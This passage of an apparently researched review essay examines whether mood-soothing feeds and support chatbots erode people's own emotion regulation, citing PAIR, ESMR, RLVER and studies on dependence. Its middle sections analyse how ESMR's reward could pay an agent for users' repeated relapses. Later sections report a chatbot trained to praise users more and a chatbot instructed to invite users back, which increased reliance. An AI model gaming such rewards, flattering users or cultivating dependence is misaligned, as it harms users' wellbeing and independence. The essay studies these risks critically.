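A video app can use other signals, such as pauses and skips, and might do better or worse than a watch. A chatbot has a bigger advantage because its users tell it what happened. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 adults a companion agent called PAIR for 14 days. Participants described an event and rated their feelings on nine-point scales before seeing any estimate. PAIR's estimates of how pleasant they felt correlated with their own ratings at 0.67, while a method that only looked up the emotional weight of each word reached 0.32. PAIR's estimates of arousal, meaning how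 activated or agitated people felt, correlated at only 0.24. Eight participants described times when PAIR identified the kind of feeling but got its strength wrong. One of them told it, in effect, that she was venting and wasn't actually mad.

The 0.67 may overstate how well PAIR tracks changes in a person's mood, because it pools everyone's sessions and so partly reflects PAIR's ability to tell cheerful people from gloomy ones. Quan and colleagues did not compare PAIR's estimates with each participant's own average, the benchmark that the watch data barely beat.

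Users can't easily tell how accurate such estimates are. After each session, participants rated how well PAIR understood them, and these ratings had almost no relation to the errors in its estimates. Participants felt understood when PAIR asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice.

### A recommender that pays for recovery

Once a system has estimated a user's mood, it needs a rule for choosing content. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule in unusual detail for ESMR, a system that recommends short videos. The researchers tested ESMR on 1,000 simulated users over 30 simulated days because they had no large record of real people's emotions and social media use.

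ESMR has two ways of choosing videos. In stable periods, it ranks them by the predicted chance that the user will watch and shows the top one. After three days in a row on which the user's main mood was negative or neutral, it switches to reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. The part that learns in this way is called the agent. Its reward has three terms:

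**reward = engagement + α × emotional recovery + β × change in features linked to mood**

The engagement term reflects watch time and scrolling. The recovery term is a fixed bonus the agent gets whenever the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The last term rewards improvements in features that a statistical method identified as likely causes of the next day's mood. α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

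In the main comparison, simulated users spent an average of 5.22 days in negative states under engagement ranking alone and 2.14 days under ESMR, while engagement fell by only 2.25%. There are two reasons to doubt that this tradeoff is as good as it looks.

Jain and colleagues defined moods by patterns of use. Their users were simulated, so nobody reported a feeling. An algorithm sorted days into groups with similar patterns, and the researchers named each group. They called days of steady viewing and frequent interaction "happy", days of passive, light use "disappointed", and days with a lot of scrolling but little watching "stressed". A classifier given engagement data then predicted these labels with 98.3% accuracy. Because the labels were themselves made from engagement data, this figure doesn't measure how accurately ESMR would detect a real person's mood.

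These definitions also make the small loss of engagement less impressive. If heavy, steady use counts as happiness, making users happier is nearly the same task as keeping them engaged. Improving users' real moods could conflict with engagement much more, since someone who feels better may put the phone down.

The other reason is a test in which Jain and colleagues removed one term of the reward at a time. It should show how much the recovery bonus contributes, and the answer is very little:

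| Measure | Full reward | Without the recovery term | Without the engagement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in negative states | 14.98 | 15.45 | 14.98 |
| Days to recover | 7.82 | 7.74 | 7.82 |
| Engagement score | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.188 |

The recovery term reduced negative days by about 3%, versus 59% in the main comparison. Users recovered very slightly faster without the recovery term, although Jain and colleagues write that they recovered more slowly. Removing the engagement term changed neither engagement nor the number of negative days. Perhaps the terms overlap so much that removing one has little effect.

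The two sets of results also differ for the full system, which leaves users with 2.14 negative days in one and 14.98 in the other. Jain and colleagues do not explain the gap. Most of the headline improvement may come from a different way of choosing videos or a different way of counting, rather than from rewarding recovery.

### What the reward would encourage

We can also analyze what the recovery bonus alone would encourage if the formula's mood estimates were perfect. Jain and colleagues did not test this, and the formula's other two terms could strengthen or weaken the bonus's effect.

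The bonus pays for each move out of a negative state, so it depends on how often a user recovers rather than on how long they feel well:

| Mood over four days | Recovery bonuses | Good days |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, good, bad, good | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, good, good, good | 1 | 3 |
| Good, good, good, good | 0 | 4 |
| Bad, neutral, bad, neutral | 2 | 0 |

An agent that got Anna over her quarrel for good would earn one bonus, while an agent that cheered her up on Tuesday, let her slide back on Wednesday and cheered her up again on Thursday would earn two. ESMR values a reward 5% less for each day of delay, but the two bonuses are still worth 1.90 times as much as one. An agent would earn no bonus for keeping her from getting upset in the first place.

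The three-day trigger limits this incentive. The agent chooses videos only after Anna has had three negative or neutral days in a row, and engagement ranking resumes when she has a good day. The agent can't earn another bonus until she has had three more negative or neutral days, so at most it could collect one about every four days instead of every two. It also has less opportunity to cause a relapse, because it isn't choosing the videos on the days when her mood drops again.

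However, the trigger does not address the case in the last row of the table. Neutral days count towards the run that keeps the agent in control, and a move from negative to neutral earns the agent the bonus. If a user alternates between negative and neutral days, the agent stays in control and receives a bonus every other day, even though the user never has a positive day.

In the simulation, the agent probably did not learn to produce large mood swings, at least with these simulated users and labels. Users' moods varied 38% less under ESMR than under engagement ranking, and the share of users who swung more than twice between intense positive and intense negative states fell from 57.5% to 0.4%. A designer could remove the incentive to produce swings by rewarding every good day, or by penalizing a relapse as much as the system rewards a recovery.

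With either change, the reward would still not measure whether Anna can recover by herself. If she rang a friend after the quarrel, felt better, and hardly opened the app that evening, ESMR would record a bad day, because it labels a sharp drop in engagement as stress. If months of soothing videos made her worse at handling quarrels, she would have more three-day bad spells, which would give the agent more chances to receive its bonus. The simulation cannot show whether this would happen, because it does not model users' ability to regulate their own emotions.

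The third term is meant to help the agent improve moods, but it may partly reward engagement a second time, because watch time, scrolling time and rising engagement were among the strongest apparent causes of a happy next day.

### How chatbots learn what to reply

A chatbot composes its replies instead of picking them from a catalogue, so training mostly determines what kind of reply it gives. Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval. People compare pairs of replies or mark a reply as good or bad, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and further training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If upset people tend to approve of replies that soothe them, this training will make the chatbot more soothing, even if nobody tells it to improve moods.

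A more direct method is to use a user's emotion as the training reward. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small Qwen language model. A larger model played an upset user with a personality, a history, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user generated inner thoughts and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score was the chatbot's reward. The chatbot's instructions were to improve its friend's mood or to make their relationship closer.

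The average score on a test of supportive conversation rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. But the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so some of the gain may come from the chatbot learning what works on the simulator. In casual conversations, which the training did not include, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. When Wang and colleagues tested the best chatbot on simulated users who were more demanding and hid more of their feelings, it scored 59.6.

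During training, the chatbot came to praise the user much more often, and it expressed deep empathy more than eight times as often. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues regard this as progress from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and it may be for someone who mainly wants to be heard. It would be less good for Anna, who has a quarrel to repair. But another language model judged that the chatbot's suggestions had become more practical and personal, and its advice, which at first lowered the simulated user's score, came to raise it.

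RLVER's reward avoids ESMR's problem with repeated recoveries because it depends only on how the user feels at the end of the conversation. It also scores each conversation separately, so the chatbot gets no extra reward if the user comes back upset the next day. But because it measures nothing after the conversation ends, it would have scored the guiding and reassuring chatbots described earlier almost equally, although people recovered better on their own after the guiding one.

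### An agent that chooses among strategies

PAIR, the companion agent that Quan and colleagues tested, explicitly chooses a kind of emotion regulation after estimating how intense the user's emotion is and how much control they have over the situation. It can choose any kind in Gross's model except situation selection. Over about ten turns, it then asks what happened, acknowledges the feeling, and suggests a step, such as starting with the easiest part of a stalled task. Each evening it summarises the day, including any corrections from the user and how earlier suggestions turned out, and uses the summary in later conversations.

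The 19 participants completed 1,093 sessions and rated their feelings before and after each one. Pleasantness ratings rose by an average of 0.53 points on a nine-point scale. They rose by 1.34 points in sessions that began with a low rating and fell by 0.11 in those that began with a high one. When participants started out anxious, their ratings rose by 1.88 points and they became calmer.

The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this was due to PAIR. When people rate a feeling twice, those who start with an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. This alone would produce gains after low ratings and losses after high ones. Describing the event may also have helped, with or without a reply, and Quan and colleagues suggest a comparison with unguided journaling. Most sessions took under three minutes, so the feelings are less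 likely to have just faded with time.

The study also did not show that the choice of strategy matters. Average gains ranged from 0.37 points for directing attention to 0.67 for changing the situation, a difference well within chance. We would expect similar gains across strategies if PAIR matched them to situations well, but also if people improved mostly because of the questions and sympathy and the strategy made little difference. Researchers would have to assign some strategies at random to separate these explanations.

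PAIR also estimated how people felt after each conversation. It put their arousal 1.1 points lower than their own ratings, so it overestimated how calm they were. This did little harm here because the participants' ratings were available. A system that used its own estimates as its reward, as ESMR does, could be rewarded for calm that people did not feel.

The update step worked unevenly. Six participants said PAIR took their corrections into account, but nine described corrections that did not last or said they had eventually stopped making them. Some participants adapted their wording instead. One softened hers because PAIR exaggerated her feelings, and another learned to name her emotion outright because PAIR otherwise underestimated it. The signals such a system receives therefore depend partly on what users have learned about it.

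Quan and colleagues also asked whether people had followed the suggestions. Of 44 answers, 24 described trying one with a good result. This gives a little evidence about what happened after the conversation, but the study did not test how well people handled an upsetting event without PAIR. One participant described PAIR's replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear" and later doubted the behaviour those replies had affirmed. Ratings at the end of each session would not have shown those doubts.

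## How outside relief could replace or weaken a person's own regulation

A feed or chatbot that reliably makes Anna feel better could still leave her worse at handling the next quarrel, in at least five ways. She might get too little practice at calming herself. She might feel calmer but still find the quarrel just as upsetting when she thinks about it again. The relief might teach her to keep going back to the system, or she might credit it with her recovery and doubt that she can manage alone. She might also never work out what she was angry about. Most of the evidence comes from research on unpleasant pictures and on the treatment of anxiety. It shows that these things can happen to people, but not how often feeds and chatbots cause them.

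### Lost practice

Regulating an emotion is a skill, and skills usually improve with practice. The psychologist Jessica Griffin compares this practice to exercising one's biceps. She gives no data for the comparison, but there is a more exact account of what practice does in the main psychological treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

In that treatment, a patient who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash. The patient expects a disaster, and it doesn't come. On the current theory, the patient learns from this gap between prediction and outcome, forming a memory of safety that competes with the old fear rather than erasing it. To notice the gap, they have to stay anxious and unsure for a while. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot can take away the discomfort,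 delay and uncertainty that this learning needs. Even a patient who tolerates distress well may fail to learn if a chatbot answers every question immediately.

Anna might similarly need to spend an hour angry, without videos, to learn that the anger fades anyway. But Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens such learning. Anna may also have got over hundreds of quarrels before she installed the app, so missing a chance to learn would not by itself mean she had lost the ability.

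A case report shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has lost an ability. In *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, Armstrong (2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s who over two years came to use ChatGPT to write emails, interpret messages from men she was dating and predict how conflicts would end. She had once been able to write an essay in a few hours after a night out, but now she stared at the screen. Armstrong could not tell whether her abilities had declined or she only believed they had. Hailey herself concluded that she had mostly lost confidence. She is only one patient, and she mostly handed over writing and judgment, although she did once ask why a song was making her cry.

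### A simple model of decline

A small model shows what the argument from lost practice requires. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *C* be a person's regulatory capacity, from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the share of upsetting episodes that they handle alone. In each period,

**change in *C* = *g* · *p* · (1 − *C*) − *d* · (1 − *p*) · *C***

The first term is learning from episodes handled alone, at a rate *g*. It shrinks as *C* approaches 1, because there is less left to learn. The second term is decay from disuse, at a rate *d*. Capacity stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

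***C* = *gp* / (*gp* + *d*(1 − *p*))**

With *g* = 0.10, the model gives these results:

| Share handled alone (*p*) | Where capacity settles if *d* = 0.02 | Periods to go from 0 to 0.8 if *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | about 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | about 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | about 160 |

The decline in the middle column is slow. If someone's capacity has settled at 0.83 and they start handling only one in ten episodes alone, it is still 0.81 after two periods and takes about 24 periods to fall to 0.60. If a period is a week, a two-week experiment would probably miss a decline that would be obvious after six months.

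The effect of outside relief depends mainly on *d*. If *d* is zero, people keep everything they have learned, and outside relief only slows learning. That hardly matters to an adult who already copes well, but it does matter to someone who is still learning, like 15-year-old Dan in the earlier table.

Nobody seems to have measured *d* for emotion regulation, and it could be zero. *Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)* describes the effects of conversational AI on self-regulation as insufficiently understood. Armstrong's difficulty with Hailey shows why patients' reports can't be used to measure *d*.

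The model also assumes that every episode handled alone is useful practice and that people learn nothing from outside help. Both assumptions are doubtful. Someone who spends an evening going over the quarrel again and again is practicing rumination. If people learned half as much from an episode with help as from one handled alone, capacity at *p* = 0.1 would settle at 0.75 instead of 0.36. So what a person learns while getting help could matter as much as how often they get it.

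### Relief that leaves the reaction intact

In the eye-tracking study *Reappraisal and Distraction Emotion Regulation Strategies*, people's ratings of negative feeling did not differ between distraction and reappraisal. But people who distracted themselves looked away from the upsetting parts of a picture within the first second. Someone who has barely looked at what upset them may react just as strongly when they meet it again.

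Thiruchselvam, Blechert and colleagues (2011), in *The temporal dynamics of emotion regulation*, compared distraction with reappraisal by measuring the late positive potential, an electrical brain response that is larger when a picture is more emotional. Participants simply watched some pictures, distracted themselves from others and reappraised the rest. Distraction reduced the response sooner than reappraisal did. Later, participants watched all the pictures again without trying to regulate their emotions. The pictures they had distracted themselves from now produced a larger response than those they had simply watched, but the reappraised pictures did not.

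Distraction therefore left people reacting more strongly than if they had done nothing. Perhaps the people who simply watched got used to the pictures, and distraction prevented this.

*When the Self Becomes Other* (Kross, 2009) reviews two experiments in which Kross and Özlem Ayduk asked participants to recall a depressing experience. Some participants analysed it as if reliving it, some analysed it as an observer would, and some distracted themselves. Taking the observer's view, which is a form of reappraisal, brought as much relief as distraction, and both brought more than reliving the experience. Participants came back a day later in one experiment and a week later in the other, and thought about the same experience again with no instructions on how to do so. This time, those who had taken the observer's view were the least upset, and they had also thought about the experience least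 in between.

If this holds for Anna, forty minutes of pottery videos will calm her on the train but do little for her meeting with the coworker on Monday. People seem to consider future encounters when they choose how to regulate their own emotions. *Regulating the blink* cites research in which people often chose reappraisal if they expected to meet the same thing several times. A video feed's selection doesn't depend on whether Anna will see the coworker again.

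Not all the evidence favours reappraisal. *Should we keep some distance from distancing?* reports that after people mentally distanced themselves from pictures, the same pictures produced more activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, both ten minutes and a week later. This happened with neutral pictures too, so the extra activity may have little to do with distress. The study also cites an experiment in which reinterpreting pictures was followed by more amygdala activity but less felt emotion. Brain responses are evidently an uncertain guide to how upset people feel, including in the experiment by Thiruchselvam and colleagues. The experiments that Kross reviews are better evidence here because participants were asked how they felt.

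All these experiments had people face the same picture or memory again. They suggest that distraction can leave a particular upset unresolved, but they don't show that it makes people worse at handling a new one. Anna might get worse at that if she distracted herself so regularly that she stopped trying anything else.

### Relief that rewards coming back

Zillmann thought that people return to whatever relieved their last bad mood. Clinical psychologists explain reassurance-seeking the same way. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that reassurance reduces anxiety, which makes the person more likely to ask again. This becomes a problem when the person doubts that the answer was sincere and needs another. For example, Hailey told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its replies and then asked it, "Are you just saying that?"

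*Reassuringly calm* (2015) reports how 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy people remembered feeling after seeking reassurance. For people with either disorder, reassurance brought short-term relief, but then the discomfort and the urge to ask returned. Both returned more strongly in people who generally sought more reassurance. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* gives a likely reason. A person who gets reassurance every time never learns that the feared event would not have happened even without the reassurance.

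Relatives and friends eventually get tired of giving reassurance, but a chatbot can keep giving it. According to Zaboski and colleagues, reassurance is more likely to interfere with learning when it comes quickly, settles the doubt completely, closely fits the particular fear, takes little effort to get, and is available repeatedly. Chatbots can meet all of these conditions, and a user can regenerate an answer until it fits. A friend who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage, while a chatbot that hedged would do less.

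If relief makes people come back for more, they will handle a smaller share of episodes alone over time. The model above holds that share fixed, so it would underestimate the decline.

However, the healthy people in *Reassuringly calm* had no significant return of discomfort or of the urge to ask. Anna, who has no anxiety disorder, might feel better after hearing that anyone would feel hurt, and not ask again. The study also relied on people's memories, so it can't show that reassurance caused the discomfort and the urge to return when they did. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has a similar weakness. It found that dependence was associated with anxiety, but anxious students may simply use chatbots more.

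Emotional support and reassurance may also have different effects. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* distinguishes asking for help to bear a feeling from asking to be made more certain that one is safe. In *Fighting OCD together*, Causier and Salkovskis (2025) had 36 people with OCD imagine getting each kind of help. Participants expected a weaker urge to seek reassurance after support than after reassurance, and they found support more acceptable. The evidence is thin because the study measured anticipated urges in imagined scenes, but it suggests that a chatbot can be warm without strengthening the urge to seek reassurance if it helps people bear not knowing instead of telling them that nothing is wrong.

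### Giving the system the credit

A person can also recover well but draw the wrong conclusion about why. The best evidence for this concerns medication. *Alprazolam and Exposure Alone and Combined in Panic Disorder with Agoraphobia* reports a trial of the sedative alprazolam and of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear. Both treatments worked, but patients who had taken alprazolam lost their gains after stopping it, while those who had received exposure kept theirs. Combining the two helped slightly more during treatment but impaired improvement afterwards.

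Withdrawal from the drug could explain this, but patients' beliefs seem to matter as well. Basoglu, Marks and colleagues (1994), in *Alprazolam and exposure for panic disorder with agoraphobia*, asked 40 patients who had improved a lot whether they credited the medication or their own efforts. Those who credited the medication, and felt less confident of coping without tablets, later lost more of their gains. The same was true, though less strongly, of patients who had taken placebos, so withdrawal cannot be the whole explanation. But some patients may have credited the tablets because they could tell their recovery was fragile.

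Powers, Smits and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Attributional Processes Concerning Medication Taking on Return of Fear*, dealt with that possibility by assigning the belief at random. Their participants, mostly students, were afraid of enclosed spaces. For treatment they lay in a closed black wooden chamber, up to five minutes at a time, six times over. Before this, 55 of them swallowed a capsule of vitamin C, which the researchers presented as a herbal supplement that might affect memory. Once the treatment was over and everyone's fear had been retested, each of the 55 watched one of three videos about what the capsule had really been. They went back into the chamber a week later. Fear is on a scale from 0 to 100:

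| What the video said about the pill | Peak fear before treatment | Just after treatment | A week later | Share whose fear reliably returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sedative that made treatment easier | 66 | 20 | 50 | 39% |
| A stimulant that made treatment harder | 65 | 20 | 16 | 0% |
| A placebo with no effect | 65 | 24 | 16 | 0% |

All three groups had the same treatment and took the same vitamin, and they had improved about equally before they saw the video. Those who heard that the pill had been a sedative became less confident that they could cope in the chamber, and this loss of confidence statistically accounted for the return of their fear. So people who have had just as much practice at facing something can still get worse at it if they come to believe that something else caused their improvement.

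The groups had only 17 to 20 people each, and the follow-up was only a week. Powers and colleagues also measured confidence just before people re-entered the chamber and did not manipulate it separately, so low confidence and high fear may both have reflected the same change. And a chatbot rarely tells its users that they owe their recovery to it, so they would have to reach that conclusion themselves.

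A chatbot may fairly easily weaken people's confidence in managing their own emotions, because its help is so visible. *Dysfunctional Social Support* cites research in which open help draws attention to people's difficulties and undermines their sense of competence, while help they don't notice avoids this. If so, a feed that calms someone without their noticing may do less harm to their confidence than a chatbot that talks them through their distress, though there may be other objections to calming people without their knowledge.

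Low confidence can also precede reliance on AI. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani, 2025) cites studies in which people with lower self-efficacy were more likely to come to rely on generative AI. If reliance then lowers their confidence further, each would cause the other, and a survey taken at one time could not separate the two effects.

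### Missing what the emotion was about

Anna's anger may be justified. If the coworker regularly takes credit for her work, the anger gives her a reason to object, and a feed that removes it every evening could help her put up with the situation for years. In Children and Screens' *Helping Kids Regulate Emotions Without Screens* (2026), the researcher Greg Wadley suggests questions for people who use technology more than they want to, such as what they are feeling, what situation is causing it, and whether they can change or avoid it. Anna can use a feed without asking herself any of these. A chatbot could ask them, and PAIR did begin by asking what had happened.

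This kind of harm can happen without any loss of skill. Anna might recover from each quarrel as well as ever but have more of them. But noticing an emotion and choosing what to do about it are part of regulatory capacity, so she would lose some capacity if she got out of the habit of asking what was wrong. Anger is not always a good guide, though. If she had slept badly and the coworker had done nothing unusual, calming down first would probably help her see that.

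Chatbots that put people's feelings into words for them may also interfere with how people come to understand those feelings. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) builds on a Stanford study of companion chatbots in which 36.3% of the chatbots' messages returned the user's words in a more polished and confident form. Kim reads earlier brain research as showing that searching for a word for an emotion helps to regulate it, whichever word the person settles on. If so, a chatbot's tidy summary might cut the search short even when it is accurate. Therapists also reflect people's words back to them, but they then wait, which can give the person time to keep searching.

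This argument is plausible but has no direct evidence, and Kim says nobody has a measure of how much searching a chatbot's reply prevents. The closest observations come from *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI companions. Users who repeatedly asked the AI to interpret or validate their feelings sometimes also expressed doubt about their own judgment, but that doubt may have been why they asked.

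In the online discussions that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* analysed, some users reported the opposite effect. They said AI gave them a space to work through difficult emotions and become more aware of them over time. The PAIR user who learned to name her emotion outright may also have got some practice at finding the word. A person who can't find any words may do better with a suggestion they can correct than with no suggestion.

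### Why outside relief may be no problem

Someone could accept all this evidence and still think the worry is misplaced. People have always had help regulating their emotions, whether from ringing a sister, putting on a record or walking by the sea. Pursuit's *Your phone, your emotions and everyday life* reports that up to half of smartphone use may be aimed at managing emotion. We don't think a man is bad at regulating his emotions because he always feels better after talking to his wife, and we don't test how well people get by with glasses by asking them to take the glasses off. On this view, what matters is how people cope with the help they actually have, and Anna nearly always has a working phone.

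Distraction is also sometimes the better choice. *Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies* cites experiments in which people still chose distraction for very upsetting pictures when researchers offered them money to choose differently. For these pictures, distraction reduced arousal more than reappraisal did. Someone who has just had terrible news may be unable to think about it differently that evening, and a few hours of television may be sensible.

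Relief may then make reappraisal easier. In a master's thesis from Tartu, *Emotsiooni regulatsiooni strateegiate kombineerimine*, Kõnnusaar (2021) tested this with 63 people. Their early brain response while reappraising a picture was smaller when they had first distracted themselves from it than when they had first watched or reappraised it. A few seconds into the picture, reappraisal worked about equally well whatever they had done before. The advantage of distraction was also no greater for very upsetting pictures, where people would need it most. This modestly supports the idea that Anna could watch the potter first and think about the coworker afterwards.

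Outside help can also keep working after the helper has gone. MacNamara et al. (2011) showed people pictures preceded by either a negative or a neutral description. Half an hour later, when people saw the pictures without descriptions, they still rated the ones that had been described negatively as more unpleasant and more arousing. If a chatbot suggests that the coworker was under pressure, Anna may keep that interpretation and use it on Monday. But if the chatbot agrees too readily that the coworker was cruel, she may keep that interpretation instead.

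Much of this seems right, and it means that using a feed or chatbot for comfort isn't always a loss. But these tools differ from glasses in two ways. Glasses are there when people need to see, whereas many of the hardest emotional moments leave no time to consult anything. When the coworker snaps at Anna in a meeting, she has only a few seconds, too little time to use her phone. A chatbot can also take the place of a friend, which glasses don't. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) points out that sharing emotions and seeking support also form, deepen and sustain relationships. If Anna tells the chatbot instead of a friend, she may feel just as much relief that night but have a weaker friendship to rely on next year.

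### Telling replacement from erosion

Two signs can help show whether the system has eroded Anna's own regulation or merely replaced it, which her relief and hours of use can't show. One is whether the same problem upsets her less over time. If she minds the coworker less each time they meet, the relief probably isn't preventing her from learning, but it may be if she minds just as much after ten soothing evenings. The other is whether she returns with new troubles or keeps asking about the same one, as people caught in reassurance seeking do.

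Observing her after she stops using the system is more informative, but the timing matters. Anyone who loses a familiar way of calming down will probably have a few bad days while they find another, and testing them on the first evening would make this look like erosion. Eroded capacity recovers more slowly in the model, where someone whose capacity had fallen to 0.36 would need about 13 periods of handling every episode alone to get back to 0.83. Someone who is back to normal after two or three quarrels probably lost a habit or some confidence rather than the skill.

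Researchers could separate skill from confidence more directly by asking people to carry out a particular strategy. Suppose Anna can reinterpret the quarrel well when asked, but never does it unprompted. This would still count as erosion, because she would recover less well on her own than she otherwise would have. But it would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, since she would need to start using an ability she already has.

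## What chatbot experiments show about coping alone and dependence

To find out whether a chatbot has changed how well people cope alone, researchers have to take the chatbot away and upset them again. Wang did this in the experiment with 380 adults described earlier. A guiding chatbot and a reassuring one brought almost equal relief (1.67 and 1.61 points), but people then recovered better on their own after the guiding one (0.99 points against 0.71). Other chatbot experiments mostly measured whom people want to talk to and how attached they become, so conclusions about coping alone depend heavily on how well Wang's result holds up.

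### Guidance and reassurance

Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.5, used the same name and sent three messages each. Wang instructed the guiding chatbot to name the person's emotion, suggest another interpretation, help them choose one feasible coping step, and stress that they could manage. The reassuring one had instructions to soothe people repeatedly, stress that it was always available, and encourage them to come back for comfort. Participants rated the two about equally warm, empathic and helpful, so perceived differences in these qualities probably don't explain the guiding chatbot's better results.

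After a three-minute neutral task, everyone read about the same new setback. It left both groups equally upset, at 4.48 on a seven-point scale. Participants wrote down how they would interpret the setback and what they would do, then rated their feelings again. The guided group recovered moderately more than the reassured group. If recovery scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the guided group would have recovered more than one from the reassured group about 65% of the time.

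The groups differed more in how much they felt they needed the AI. Reassured people averaged 4.32 on a seven-point scale when asked whether they would need it to feel better in a similar moment, and guided people averaged 3.31. But the reassuring chatbot had just told people to come back, and some of the questions nearly repeated its words. When Wang removed the closest matches, the gap in felt need shrank from 1.01 points to 0.74, and the gap in intentions to rely on the AI from 0.63 to 0.41.

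Participants' behavior gave less clear results than their self-reports. At the end, they could continue with general written guidance or ask for another AI reply. In the reassured group, 36.8% asked for the AI, compared with 27.9% in the guided group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The guided group also had a head start on the task without AI, which asked people to reinterpret a setback and plan a response, because the chatbot had helped them do this minutes before. Two raters, who didn't know which chatbot each person had used, scored the written answers on the four things the guiding chatbot had just practised with people: naming the emotion, reinterpreting the event, proposing a feasible step and keeping a sense of agency. Even so, guided people scored only 7.92 out of 12, against 7.56 for the others. The fall in negative feeling is better evidence because it doesn't depend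 on this scoring, but recent practice could have produced it too. A week later, the advantage might have disappeared, or grown if people had kept using what they practised.

Wang's two chatbots differed in several ways at once, so we also can't tell which part of the reassurance mattered. Anna might come to feel she needs a chatbot because it invites her back, rather than because it soothes her. In that case, a chatbot that guided her well and then invited her back could have the same effect.

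Wang wrote down the hypotheses and analyses in advance, but in an internal record rather than a public registry, so outsiders can't check them. The lack of public registration is unlikely to explain the difference in recovery, which was several times its margin of error. A more serious problem is that the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that reassurance lowered anyone's capacity.

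Confidence may be part of the explanation. Guided people reported more confidence in their ability to regulate their emotions (5.09 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale), and more confident people wrote better answers. This fits the vitamin pill experiment, in which people who credited a sedative lost confidence and became afraid again. But Wang did not vary confidence separately, and calculated that a moderately strong unmeasured influence on both confidence and writing would be enough to explain the apparent link.

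### Whom people turn to next

A chatbot could also change Anna's habits without changing her skill, since she might start talking to it about her quarrels instead of to a friend. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how people's preferences change after they talk to an AI.

In two of their experiments, people recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people got the one they had not chosen. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6. Across both, 944 people shared an experience.

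About two thirds of these people had chosen the chatbot, and they generally expected a stranger to be much more judgmental. When they got the chatbot, they found the conversation more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a stranger did. People who had wanted a person but got the chatbot were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a stranger, but they didn't find the conversation more empathic or enjoyable. The chatbot's replies don't explain this difference, because a language model rated them as no more empathic for one group than for the other. So studies of people who like talking to chatbots may overstate how much comfort one would give someone who turns to it because nobody else is awake.

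Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again, even if they didn't want it at first.

Their counts suggest that most of the difference between the groups came from the human conversations. Of the people assigned to the chatbot, about 68% had chosen AI beforehand, and that share barely rose. Of those assigned to a stranger, about 62% had chosen AI beforehand, and that share fell to 45.5%. People who talked to a stranger found them much less judgmental than they had feared, which may be why so many changed their minds. If the conversations did cause the drop, five minutes with a kind stranger can reduce some of a chatbot's appeal. But the experiments had no group that talked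 to nobody, so we can't be sure how preferences would have changed anyway.

### The 28-day trial

Shi and colleagues also report a trial they ran with OpenAI, in which they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. They could choose both.

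| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups differed somewhat before the trial, and the researchers adjusted for this. The personal group still moved further towards AI, and further away from people, than the non-personal group. The open-ended group also moved further towards AI, but its move away from people could be due to chance.

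Familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain these shifts, because the non-personal group also talked to it every day. Preference for AI rose nearly as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, though emotional support made up only about 10% of the open-ended group's conversations, compared with about 43% of the personal group's. Perhaps a few such conversations are enough to raise this preference. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* notes that nobody had prompted the chatbot to act as an emotional supporter.

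People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, even after accounting for their earlier preference. But people who open up to a chatbot give it more feelings to validate, so this link may mainly reflect who opened up.

The analysis also excluded more than 60% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because they missed daily conversations or surveys. People who enjoyed talking to ChatGPT may have been more likely to keep going.

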